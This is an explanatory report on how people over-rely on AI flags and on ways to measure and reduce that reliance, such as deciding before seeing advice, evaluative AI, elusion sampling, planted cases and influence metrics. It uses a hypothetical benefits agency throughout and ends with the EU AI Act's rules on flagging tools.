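False assurances affected Liu and Gao's language models less when the models checked each note in a separate step. Designers have tried similar measures with people, changing when reviewers see a tool's output, what the output contains and what reviewers must do before acting on it. In most of the tests, members of the public did small tasks, often with a simulated AI, so the results are better evidence of which designs can help than of how much those designs would help a caseworker.

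### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

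In two conditions, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
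| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. They didn't improve overall accuracy, and people using them still did much worse than the AI alone. The three designs had similar results, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

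Participants found the forcing designs more complex and, on average, rated them only slightly lower for trust and preference. But the conditions they liked and trusted least were the ones in which they did best when the AI was wrong. An agency that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to compare the effect of forcing on people who enjoy effortful thinking more and those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredients) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thinking more. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The gains for the ingredient to remove were much closer, at 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between the two groups is mixed.

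Later work shows that bad advice can still mislead people who have already made their own judgement. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images before they saw any AI feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

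*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed a first reading. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a good reason to change. Others said they trusted the AI more than themselves, the main reason when residents changed only their confidence. People can also anchor on their first judgement, as seems to have happened with the Douglas County teams that explained away scores they disagreed with.

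### Controlling the order of information

Forensic laboratories have a stricter version of judging first, called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, so that the suspect's print can't influence which features she notices. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI increased its use of a linear approach partly in response to criticism of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

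An expanded version covers all the information in a case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. They never see information that is irrelevant to their task.

The problem this method addresses is well documented. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgements of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. That figure doesn't show how much of the bias a better sequence would remove.

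*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match and markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. The paper uses the model to answer critics who object that context makes decisions more accurate. Their objection is stronger for information whose relevance is disputed. A previous overpayment may be relevant to a claim, or it may only make a caseworker suspicious. Somebody has to decide whether it is relevant, and a mistake could hide evidence she needs.

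When software controls the screen, the agency can easily show the tool's score and reason last. Hiding the flag itself is harder, because if only flagged files reach the caseworker, she knows that the tool has flagged every file she opens.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A tool could also avoid giving an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which lets people choose a possible answer and see the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", in which the system gives an answer and explains why it is correct.

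Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called weight of evidence. For a possible answer h and a fact x, the weight is

log [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

Suppose a recent change of job appears in 30% of wrong benefit claims and 10% of correct ones. The ratio is 3, so a job change is evidence that a claim is wrong, and the weight of that evidence is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If a matching payslip appears in 20% of wrong claims and 60% of correct ones, its weight is about −1.1 and the two facts cancel out. Adding the weights assumes that the two facts occur independently of each other among wrong claims and among correct ones.

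Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, with help from an AI that was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices.

| | Answer and evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
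| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average squared error (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence about each possible price made somewhat better judgements and took no longer to make them. But selective or misleading evidence can steer people just as a recommendation can. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone who relied on it chose medium.

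An independent test didn't find the same benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people estimate whether each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The average squared error was 0.230 with evaluative AI, 0.200 with no AI and 0.173 with only a recommendation, but the differences were not statistically significant. People took about 52 seconds per estimate with evaluative AI and 41 seconds with only a recommendation.

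Kornowicz's participants had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% did so every time. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 personal characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Even without a recommendation, people apparently still relied on the AI for some of their thinking. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and used an AI that was wrong twice as often, which may explain some of the difference in results.

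### Explanations that are easy to check

In many experiments, explanations have left overreliance unchanged or increased it, although an explanation should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence without examining its content. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong suggestions misled people whether they were presented as plain labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text.

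In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

One set of experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small or medium mazes, but it reduced this overreliance in large ones, where finding the exit unaided took much more work. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right") that people had to trace themselves, they relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with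 no explanation.

In a small exploratory test using mazes, the AI's suggested route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made errors easier to see. None of the 15 participants followed a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they solved correctly also reduced overreliance. Both results fit the argument that people are more likely to check an AI's answer when checking takes less effort or brings a larger reward.

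The maze explanations were easier to check than many real ones because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A statement that "income pattern contributed 40% to this score" gives a caseworker no such mistake to look for. A link to the payslip and the wage report gives them something to check, although it won't reveal a missing dependant. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that breaking advice into transparent steps helped in difficult tasks with misleading advice, but not in general.

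### Questions and delays

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues) proposes software that supports human oversight of medical decision systems by putting questions to the person who decides. In the benefits office, it might prompt a caseworker to say which document would change her mind. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and Thill, 2025) organises possible questions for clinicians and reports comments from five researchers, but those comments can't show whether the questions improve decisions.

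*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The experiment gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

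Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking what-if questions as well seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. Users still found the what-if questions more helpful, which is another sign that popularity is a poor measure of how well these designs work.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) points out that extra questions can also make people doubt good advice. In its experiment, displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. An agency could also adjust the intervention to the reviewer's current trust in the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), giving reasons against the AI's advice reduced overreliance when trust was high, and giving reasons for it reduced underreliance when trust was low. Using both together didn't weaken either effect. But such a system would need a good estimate of each reviewer's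 trust, and it would deliberately steer the reviewer's decisions.

### Training and warnings

Training and warnings are inexpensive and don't slow each decision, but the evidence for them is weak. Warnings didn't stop medical students in Lyell's study from following false alerts, and AI training didn't fully protect physicians in Qazi's study from planted errors. Both may still have helped somewhat, because Lyell's study had no unwarned group and Qazi's had no untrained group for comparison.

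Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than education did. This makes sense if people understand the risk but don't think of it while working. Knowing the subject seems to help a little. When wrong suggestions appeared as plain labels in *AI Knows Best?*, tutors went wrong in 66.0% of cases and members of the public in 75.5%.

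*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice, and that they train on simulated cases where the advice is deliberately wrong. This training may work better than a lecture, but it still needs to be compared with ordinary training.

### Does friction make people reject good advice?

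All these extra steps could reduce errors on wrong flags simply by making people more suspicious of every flag. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 people, used two measures that separate such suspicion from better judgement. Sensitivity is how well people distinguish cases that have a feature from those that don't, and the decision criterion is how readily they say the feature is present. An ideal design would improve sensitivity, while one that only makes people more suspicious would shift the criterion.

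The results from Buçinca and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that people were correct on about 72% of those questions when they saw suggestions immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, forcing improves overall accuracy when

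19w > 5(1 − w)

In the house-price experiment, showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with its right answers by 6.6 points. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had found the right one, showing evidence would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong at least 24% of the time.

The objection is therefore sound for tools that are nearly always right. This kind of friction might do more harm than good for a scan reader with a 3% error rate. The benefits tool is different because 65% of its flags are wrong. These break-even points are approximate, since people's willingness to rely on a tool probably changes with its error rate. They are also calculated as if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

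People who judge first can still benefit from good advice. Based on the gains and losses reported in the medical imaging study, seeing the AI's feedback after giving an initial answer would have improved average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 74% of the time. But experts may be more reluctant to change their answers. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who judged first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

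In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to use correct advice 64.5% of the time, which suggests that a wrong first judgement is hard to change once an AI has confirmed it.

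### A workflow for the 400 flagged claims

Suppose four caseworkers share the 400 flagged claims each month, and each review takes 30 minutes, for a total of 200 hours. The times here are invented, but they show where the extra work comes from. The agency could combine the more promising measures as follows.

| Step | Files | Extra minutes per file | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a provisional decision before seeing the score or reason | 400 | 3 | 20 |
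| Open the records that support and contradict the flag | 400 | 3 | 20 |
| Answer one question before cutting a payment or changing the provisional decision | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Practise on past wrong flags, one hour per caseworker | – | – | 4 |
| Total | | | 54 |

The caseworker reviewing the claimant with $500 of back pay and an unrecorded second child reads his whole file, finds the school letter, and provisionally decides to raise the payment. The tool displays the wage discrepancy only after she has made this decision. It links to the employer's report and to the payslip that explains the discrepancy, and never displays "high risk". If she now wants to treat the $500 as undeclared income, the software prompts her to state what that assumes about the money and which document confirms it.

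The extra 54 hours increase the workload by 27%. Suppose caseworkers currently act on 20% of the 260 wrong flags, which harms 52 people. If overreliance fell by roughly a quarter, as it did in the experiments by Buçinca and by Le, 13 or 14 fewer people would be harmed each month. But caseworkers would miss another 7 to 9 real errors if their accuracy on the 140 correct flags fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Experienced caseworkers with full files might do better on both counts, so the agency should try the workflow on some of its files before adopting it.

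Without extra staff, the workflow would also leave some files unreviewed. Each file would take 37.5 minutes, so after the practice sessions the team would have time for only about 314. They would skip the 86 lowest-scoring files, about one in five of which contains an error, and so miss about 17 errors. The agency could reduce this number by using the extra steps only when a caseworker is about to cut a payment, but she would then see the tool's reason before forming a view of the other claims.

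This workflow doesn't help the people behind the 60 wrong claims that the tool didn't flag. Most of the other measures have the same limit, because reviewers see a question or a better explanation only on the files they open. Judging first can protect against missed cases if the reviewer reads everything, as the doctors in the Ueda study did. In the benefits office, spending just ten minutes on each of the 9,600 unflagged claims would take 1,600 hours a month, eight times the team's current workload, so the agency would need to check a sample instead.

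## How can an organisation measure what the tool leaves out and how far it sways reviewers?

The benefits example assumed that 60 of the 9,600 claims the tool doesn't flag are wrong. A real agency wouldn't know that number, but it could estimate it by checking a random sample of those claims. Measuring the tool's effect on caseworkers takes more work, because a caseworker who agrees with a flag might have reached the same view without it.

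### Sampling the unflagged claims

Lawyers have the same problem in large lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents and may use software to find them among millions. To check the software, lawyers often use an elusion test. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, defines the test's sample as a random selection from all the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. People read the sample, and the share of relevant documents in it approximates the share in the whole set.

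Suppose the agency draws 480 of its 9,600 unflagged claims at random. Experienced caseworkers review them without the tool's score, mixed with other files so that they can't tell which ones the tool passed over. They find 3 errors, which suggests a total of

(3 / 480) × 9,600 = 60

The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because another sample could easily have contained one error or six. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.13% to 1.8%. If the true rate were 1.8%, a sample of 480 would contain three or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.13%, three or more errors would be equally rare. The agency could therefore be missing between 12 and 175 errors. If staff found 140 errors in the flagged files, the tool's recall is between 44% and 92%.

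A larger sample narrows the range slowly. The table assumes that each review takes 30 minutes and that errors keep turning up at the same rate.

| Unflagged claims checked | Errors found | Review time | Missed errors (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 3 | 240 hours | 12 to 175 | 44% to 92% |
| 960 | 6 | 480 hours | 22 to 130 | 52% to 86% |
| 1,920 | 12 | 960 hours | 31 to 105 | 57% to 82% |

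The team spends 200 hours a month on flagged claims, so even the smallest sample would more than double its work. It could check 40 unflagged claims a month instead and combine the results after a year, but it would have to leave the tool unchanged for that year or accept an average over several versions. (The same sample would supply the findings needed to correct a feedback loop.)

Quoting a margin of error and confidence level can hide how little a sample reveals. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this phrase just means a random sample of about 2,400. In the benefits office, 2% of the unflagged claims is 192 claims, more than three times the number that are wrong. The 2% margin assumes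 a worst-case error rate near 50%, so an interval calculated from the number of errors found in the sample would be narrower and more useful.

### Why rare errors are expensive to rule out

Checking more flagged claims can't replace sampling unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this with an argument that also applies to benefits. If caseworkers found identical errors in the flagged claims in two different months, the agency's records would be the same for both, even if every unflagged claim was correct in one month and wrong in the other. No calculation based on those records can therefore put a useful limit on what the tool missed.

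A sample with no errors doesn't prove that none exist either. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of drawing n claims without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the "rule of three". If a sample of n claims has no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would need 299 error-free claims to be that confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, and about 3,000 to be that confident that fewer than 0.1% are. To be 95% sure that none of the 9,600 claims is wrong, it would have to check 9,120 of them without finding an error.

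Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no other procedure does much better if its guarantee must hold wherever the errors are. To rule out m missed errors among N unflagged claims, any such procedure has to check a number of claims roughly proportional to N/m. An agency with a good idea of where errors lie can still improve its estimate. In the earlier threshold table, 40 of the 60 missed errors were in the 600 claims just below the threshold, so it would make sense to sample those claims more heavily and adjust the estimate to account for that.

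Finding out which kinds of error the tool misses takes even more data. Tool A misses 10 overpayments and 50 underpayments, so three missed errors sampled at random would all be underpayments 58% of the time. But if the tool missed both kinds equally, that would still happen one time in eight. The agency would have reason to suspect that the tool misses more underpayments than overpayments, but couldn't be confident of it.

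If the agency then uses those three errors to improve the tool, it needs a new sample to test the new version. The old sample would make the tool look better than it is, because the changes target those errors.

### When reviewers lose what the tool found

An elusion test, which samples the documents a tool has discarded, measures only what the tool missed. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, software ranked 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, and contract lawyers decided which were relevant. The elusion test found no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall, meaning that every relevant document had been found. A subject expert then reviewed a random 1,000 documents from the whole collection and judged 73 of them relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, the process had found only 64% of the relevant documents.

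*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data. The software had selected 97% of the documents the expert considered relevant, so nearly all the losses came afterwards, when contract lawyers rejected relevant documents. Even with a sample of 1,000 documents, the 95% interval for the 64% figure ran from 52% to 75%.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose caseworkers wrongly dismiss 20 of the 140 correct flags and act on 52 of the 260 wrong ones, so they record 172 errors. With an estimated 60 errors among the unflagged claims, the agency would report that it catches 172 out of 232, or 74%. The caseworkers have actually caught 120 of the 200 real errors, or 60%.

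It could avoid this by sampling confirmed flags, dismissed flags and unflagged claims separately. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes two American lawsuits in which the court rejected an elusion sample on its own and required samples of all three groups. Its author has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

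The people who check the sample can also be wrong. The expert in the Redgrave study rejected 61% of the documents that the contract lawyers had called relevant. Cormack and Grossman also cite a study in which one expert judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he marked at least once, he marked between 60% and 81% both times. When errors are rare, even a few checking mistakes can distort the estimate. If the agency's checkers wrongly faulted 0.5% of correct claims, they would add two or three false errors to a sample of 480 and nearly double the estimate. A second person could review each suspected error with little extra work and correct these mistakes, but would not see the errors that the first checker overlooked. And if a missing dependant appears only in school records, a checker who reads only the claim file will miss it, as the tool did.

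### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

Every month, American states draw a random sample of households in SNAP, the country's food-benefit programme. Auditors interview these households again and collect new information instead of relying only on the case file. The results measure payment errors without depending on any tool's flags. They will matter much more from October 2027, when a 2025 law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their over- and underpayments reach 6% of the total.

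*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used the audit data to simulate checks made before benefits are paid. In one version, reviewers check only the discrepancies that a language model has flagged in the case file. In another, they check those flags and then search unflagged cases for errors, starting with those that a statistical model rates as riskiest.

| Assumption | Checking an AI flag | Ordinary review |
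|---|---|---|
| Errors within reach | Those visible in the case file | Any in the part of the case checked |
| Share of visible errors that the AI flags | 80% | – |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | – |
| Time | 5 minutes per flag | 10 minutes per part |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects a real error | 80% | 50% |

Twenty-seven of the jurisdictions studied started at or above 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below 6%, and flags combined with ordinary review brought 26 below it. Ordinary review guided only by risk scores brought 25 below it, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

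Under these assumptions, the AI flags 80 of every 100 visible errors and reviewers correct 64. Raising the flagged share to all 100 increased the number of successful jurisdictions only from 19 to 21. Changing which kinds of error the AI could detect moved the number from 14 to 27. An agency in this position would probably gain more from giving the tool a new source of data than from improving its accuracy on the existing file.

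The combination failed only in the District of Columbia, partly because reviewers checked only the flagged parts of each flagged case. When Chohlas-Wood let them search the rest of those cases too, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, though usually at a higher cost. Reviewers who check only what is flagged can therefore miss other errors in the same case.

The simulation in this study created flags from the recorded errors by deleting some and adding false ones, without a language model reading any case files. Its results therefore depend on detection and correction rates that nobody has yet measured. The simulation also used hindsight to choose the best parts of a case to check, and it left out the cost of developing the software and any delay to claimants.

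### Comparing the tool with another search

A second tool can find missed errors much faster than random checks. Suppose tool B flags 400 claims, 150 of which tool A also flagged. Staff who read the other 250 would find the 40 errors that only B catches, or about one error in every six claims. In a random sample of unflagged claims, they would find one error in every 160.

The overlap between the tools can also give an estimate of the total. Each tool catches 140 errors, and 100 of these are the same. If the tools work independently, A should catch the same share of all errors as it does of B's, which is 100 out of 140. The estimated total is then

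140 × 140 / 100 = 196

That is close to the true figure of 200, but only by coincidence. A catches 90 overpayments and B catches 50 of the same ones, so the same formula gives a total of 90 overpayments. It also gives 90 underpayments. The sum of 180 is exactly the number of errors the two tools have found, so the agency would conclude that none were left, even though 20 that neither tool can detect would remain.

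*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate estimate of this general kind to legal documents and reports good results in simulations. But two tools that use the same records, or two language models with similar training, tend to miss the same things, so their agreement makes both appear to miss less than they do.

People can do the second search instead. The consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI recruiting tool with its own manual selection, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. The tool left out candidates whom the human reviewers preferred, so West Monroe worked with the vendor to adjust it. The comparison couldn't show whose choices were better, because nobody knows how the omitted candidates would have performed. After the adjustment, the tool would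 also be more likely to overlook the same good candidates as the reviewers.

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener marks it as a threat, the software shows her that it was artificial. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. Real weapons are too rare for an airport to measure a screener's performance from them alone, so it uses her record of hits and misses on the inserted images.

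Planted images may also improve detection, because people in laboratory searches tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and planted images make them less rare. An improvement with real weapons is harder to show. A screener whose score rises may have learned to recognise the software's stock of images, and a real weapon that gets past her usually leaves no record. The case for using planted images to measure attention is therefore stronger than the case for using them to catch more weapons.

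The benefits agency could put false flags on closed claims it knows are correct and mix them into the normal workload, making sure no decision on them reaches a real claimant. If caseworkers wrongly cut 6 of 30 planted claims, their rate of commission errors is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem in the office, but not to rank individual caseworkers.

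Planted cases test only the mistakes that somebody thought of planting. If staff recognise the planted cases, or are more careful because they know about them, the results will be better than those of their ordinary work. Planted cases also can't show what happens to unflagged claims that nobody opens.

### What an override rate can show

Agencies that test a fraud model's accuracy often know little about what examiners do with its scores. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that their pilots and audits should cover both. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. A low rate can mean that the tool is good or that reviewers are accepting its flags without checking them.

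Suppose a tool flags 400 claims and is right about 380. One team examines every file and rejects the 20 wrong flags, while another rejects 20 at random.

| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Correct flags accepted | 380 of 380 | 361 of 380 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The override rate is more informative if the agency already knows the tool's precision. Of the original benefits tool's 400 flags, 260 are wrong. A team that rejected only 20 flags must have accepted at least 240 wrong ones, even if all 20 rejections were correct.

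Williams recommends instead measuring how often people accept correct output and, separately, how often they catch incorrect output. The careful team scores 100% on both, while the random team accepts 95% of correct output and catches 5% of incorrect output. To calculate these rates, the agency needs someone to establish the right answer independently for a sample of files. The rates still don't show how much the tool influences caseworkers, because a caseworker who accepts a correct flag might have found the error without it.

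### Measuring whether the tool changed a decision

To separate influence from agreement, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the tool's output. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) collects measures that use three facts about each case: whether the reviewer's first decision was right, whether the tool was right, and whether the reviewer's final decision was right.

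Suppose caseworkers judge 200 claims, see the tool's verdict on each, and then decide again. The tool is right on 160 of them. The tool and the caseworker are both right from the start on 120 claims and both wrong on 15, and none of those decisions change. The other 65 claims divide as follows.

| First decision | Tool | Final decision | Label | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected | 24 |
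| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Unmoved | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Misled | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted | 15 |

With N for the total number of claims, the main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the tool / N | 169/200 = 84.5% |
| Deference strength | Changes that match the tool / N | 34/200 = 17% |
| Automation bias | [misled / (N − misled)] × [(N − resisted) / resisted] | (10/190) × (185/15) = 0.65 |
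| Self-anchoring bias | [unmoved / (N − unmoved)] × [(N − corrected) / corrected] | (16/184) × (176/24) = 0.64 |
| AI decision impact | Odds of being right at the end / odds of being right at first | (159/41) / (145/55) = 1.47 |
| Influence index | Chance-corrected agreement at the end − the same at first | 0.69 − 0.35 = 0.34 |

The influence index here assumes that caseworkers and the tool would agree half the time by chance. Final agreement of 84.5% then gives an index of (0.845 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.69, and initial agreement of 67.5% gives 0.35.

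The tool changed decisions, mostly for the better. By the rule that Campagner and colleagues use, its automation bias ratio of 0.65 is not a significant sign of bias, because it is below 1. But the caseworkers gave up a correct answer in 10 of the 25 cases (40%) where the tool contradicted one. An agency should look at that percentage as well as the ratio.

Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four medical studies, which they describe as covering 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. (The four groups they list add up to 314 people.)

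| | Endoscopy | Spine X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Deference strength | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Doctors agreed with the AI about equally often in the X-ray and MRI studies, but it had the most influence in the X-ray study and almost none in the MRI study. The MRI radiologists were already right 79% of the time and rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it. This contrast is a good reason not to measure influence by agreement, but the exact values are less certain because the X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, and the MRI index is positive in every reported subgroup even though the overall figure is zero.

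Another of their measures, appropriate influence, subtracts the good reliance expected by chance. It was slightly below zero overall (−0.05). That result may be less bad than it looks, because when the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the measure gives credit only if the doctor becomes more confident, which is impossible for a doctor who was already certain.

All of these measures require reviewers to record a decision before they see the tool's output. Deciding first can make people less likely to follow wrong advice, so such a test may understate the tool's influence in an office where reviewers see the score as soon as they open the file.

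### Withholding the tool from some reviewers

A randomised trial avoids that problem because nobody has to decide twice. The agency could hide the flags on a random half of the flagged claims and mix those files with unflagged ones, so that caseworkers can't guess which claims had their flags hidden. Independent checkers would then establish which claims were wrong.

Suppose the trial includes 260 correct claims that the tool has flagged. Caseworkers cut 26 of the 130 with a visible flag (20%) and 8 of the 130 with a hidden one (6%). Showing the flag therefore raises the share of correct claims that are wrongly cut by about 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22 points. The same comparison on claims that contain errors would show how many more errors caseworkers correct when they see the flag. An agency needs both results to judge whether the tool helps on balance.

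To detect selective adherence, the agency would need a trial large enough to compare groups of claimants. Hiding flags during the trial may leave some errors uncorrected, though checkers can fix those they find afterwards.

Caseworkers who have used the tool for years keep the habits they formed with it when the flags are hidden. They may still look first for wage discrepancies, as they learned to do with the tool, or may have lost the skill of finding a missing dependant without it. Hiding the flags for a month therefore measures only the effect of showing them. To learn how its staff would work if they had never had the tool, an agency needs a comparison office that hasn't adopted it.

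## What does the law require of tools that only flag?

An agency can learn how much a flagging tool influences its caseworkers by hiding the flags on half of the files. Before anyone uses the tool, the agency's lawyers have to work out whether software that only flags claims counts as deciding them, or as influencing the decisions enough for legal duties to apply.

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies a tool by the purpose its maker intends, while the test under EU data protection law is how far a person was really involved in an individual decision.

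### Exemptions under the AI Act

The AI Act lists specific uses of AI in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, public benefits and border control. A tool intended for a listed use is normally "high-risk". Organisations may still sell and use it. However, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider (usually the developer) must assess and reduce its risks, document it in detail and register it in an EU database. The deployer (the organisation that uses the tool) must tell the people affected and assign competent staff to oversee it.

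Article 6(3) exempts some tools in these areas because they don't materially influence decisions. A tool can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, issued on 19 May 2026, give examples of each.

| Exempt task | Example that can qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Ranking the documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
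| Improving the result of finished human work | Checking an exam a teacher has written for ambiguous wording | Producing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a claim | Evaluating the claim or recommending a decision |

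None of these exemptions applies if the tool profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or finances. A tool that scores claimants for fraud risk would almost certainly be profiling them, but a customs tool that scores shipments might not be profiling anyone, because it assesses the goods.

Providers judge for themselves whether their tools are exempt. They must record their reasons and register the tool, and authorities can later overrule them and impose penalties. But providers make this judgement before the tool goes on the market, when nobody can yet observe how reviewers respond to it.

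The guidelines aren't law. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft.

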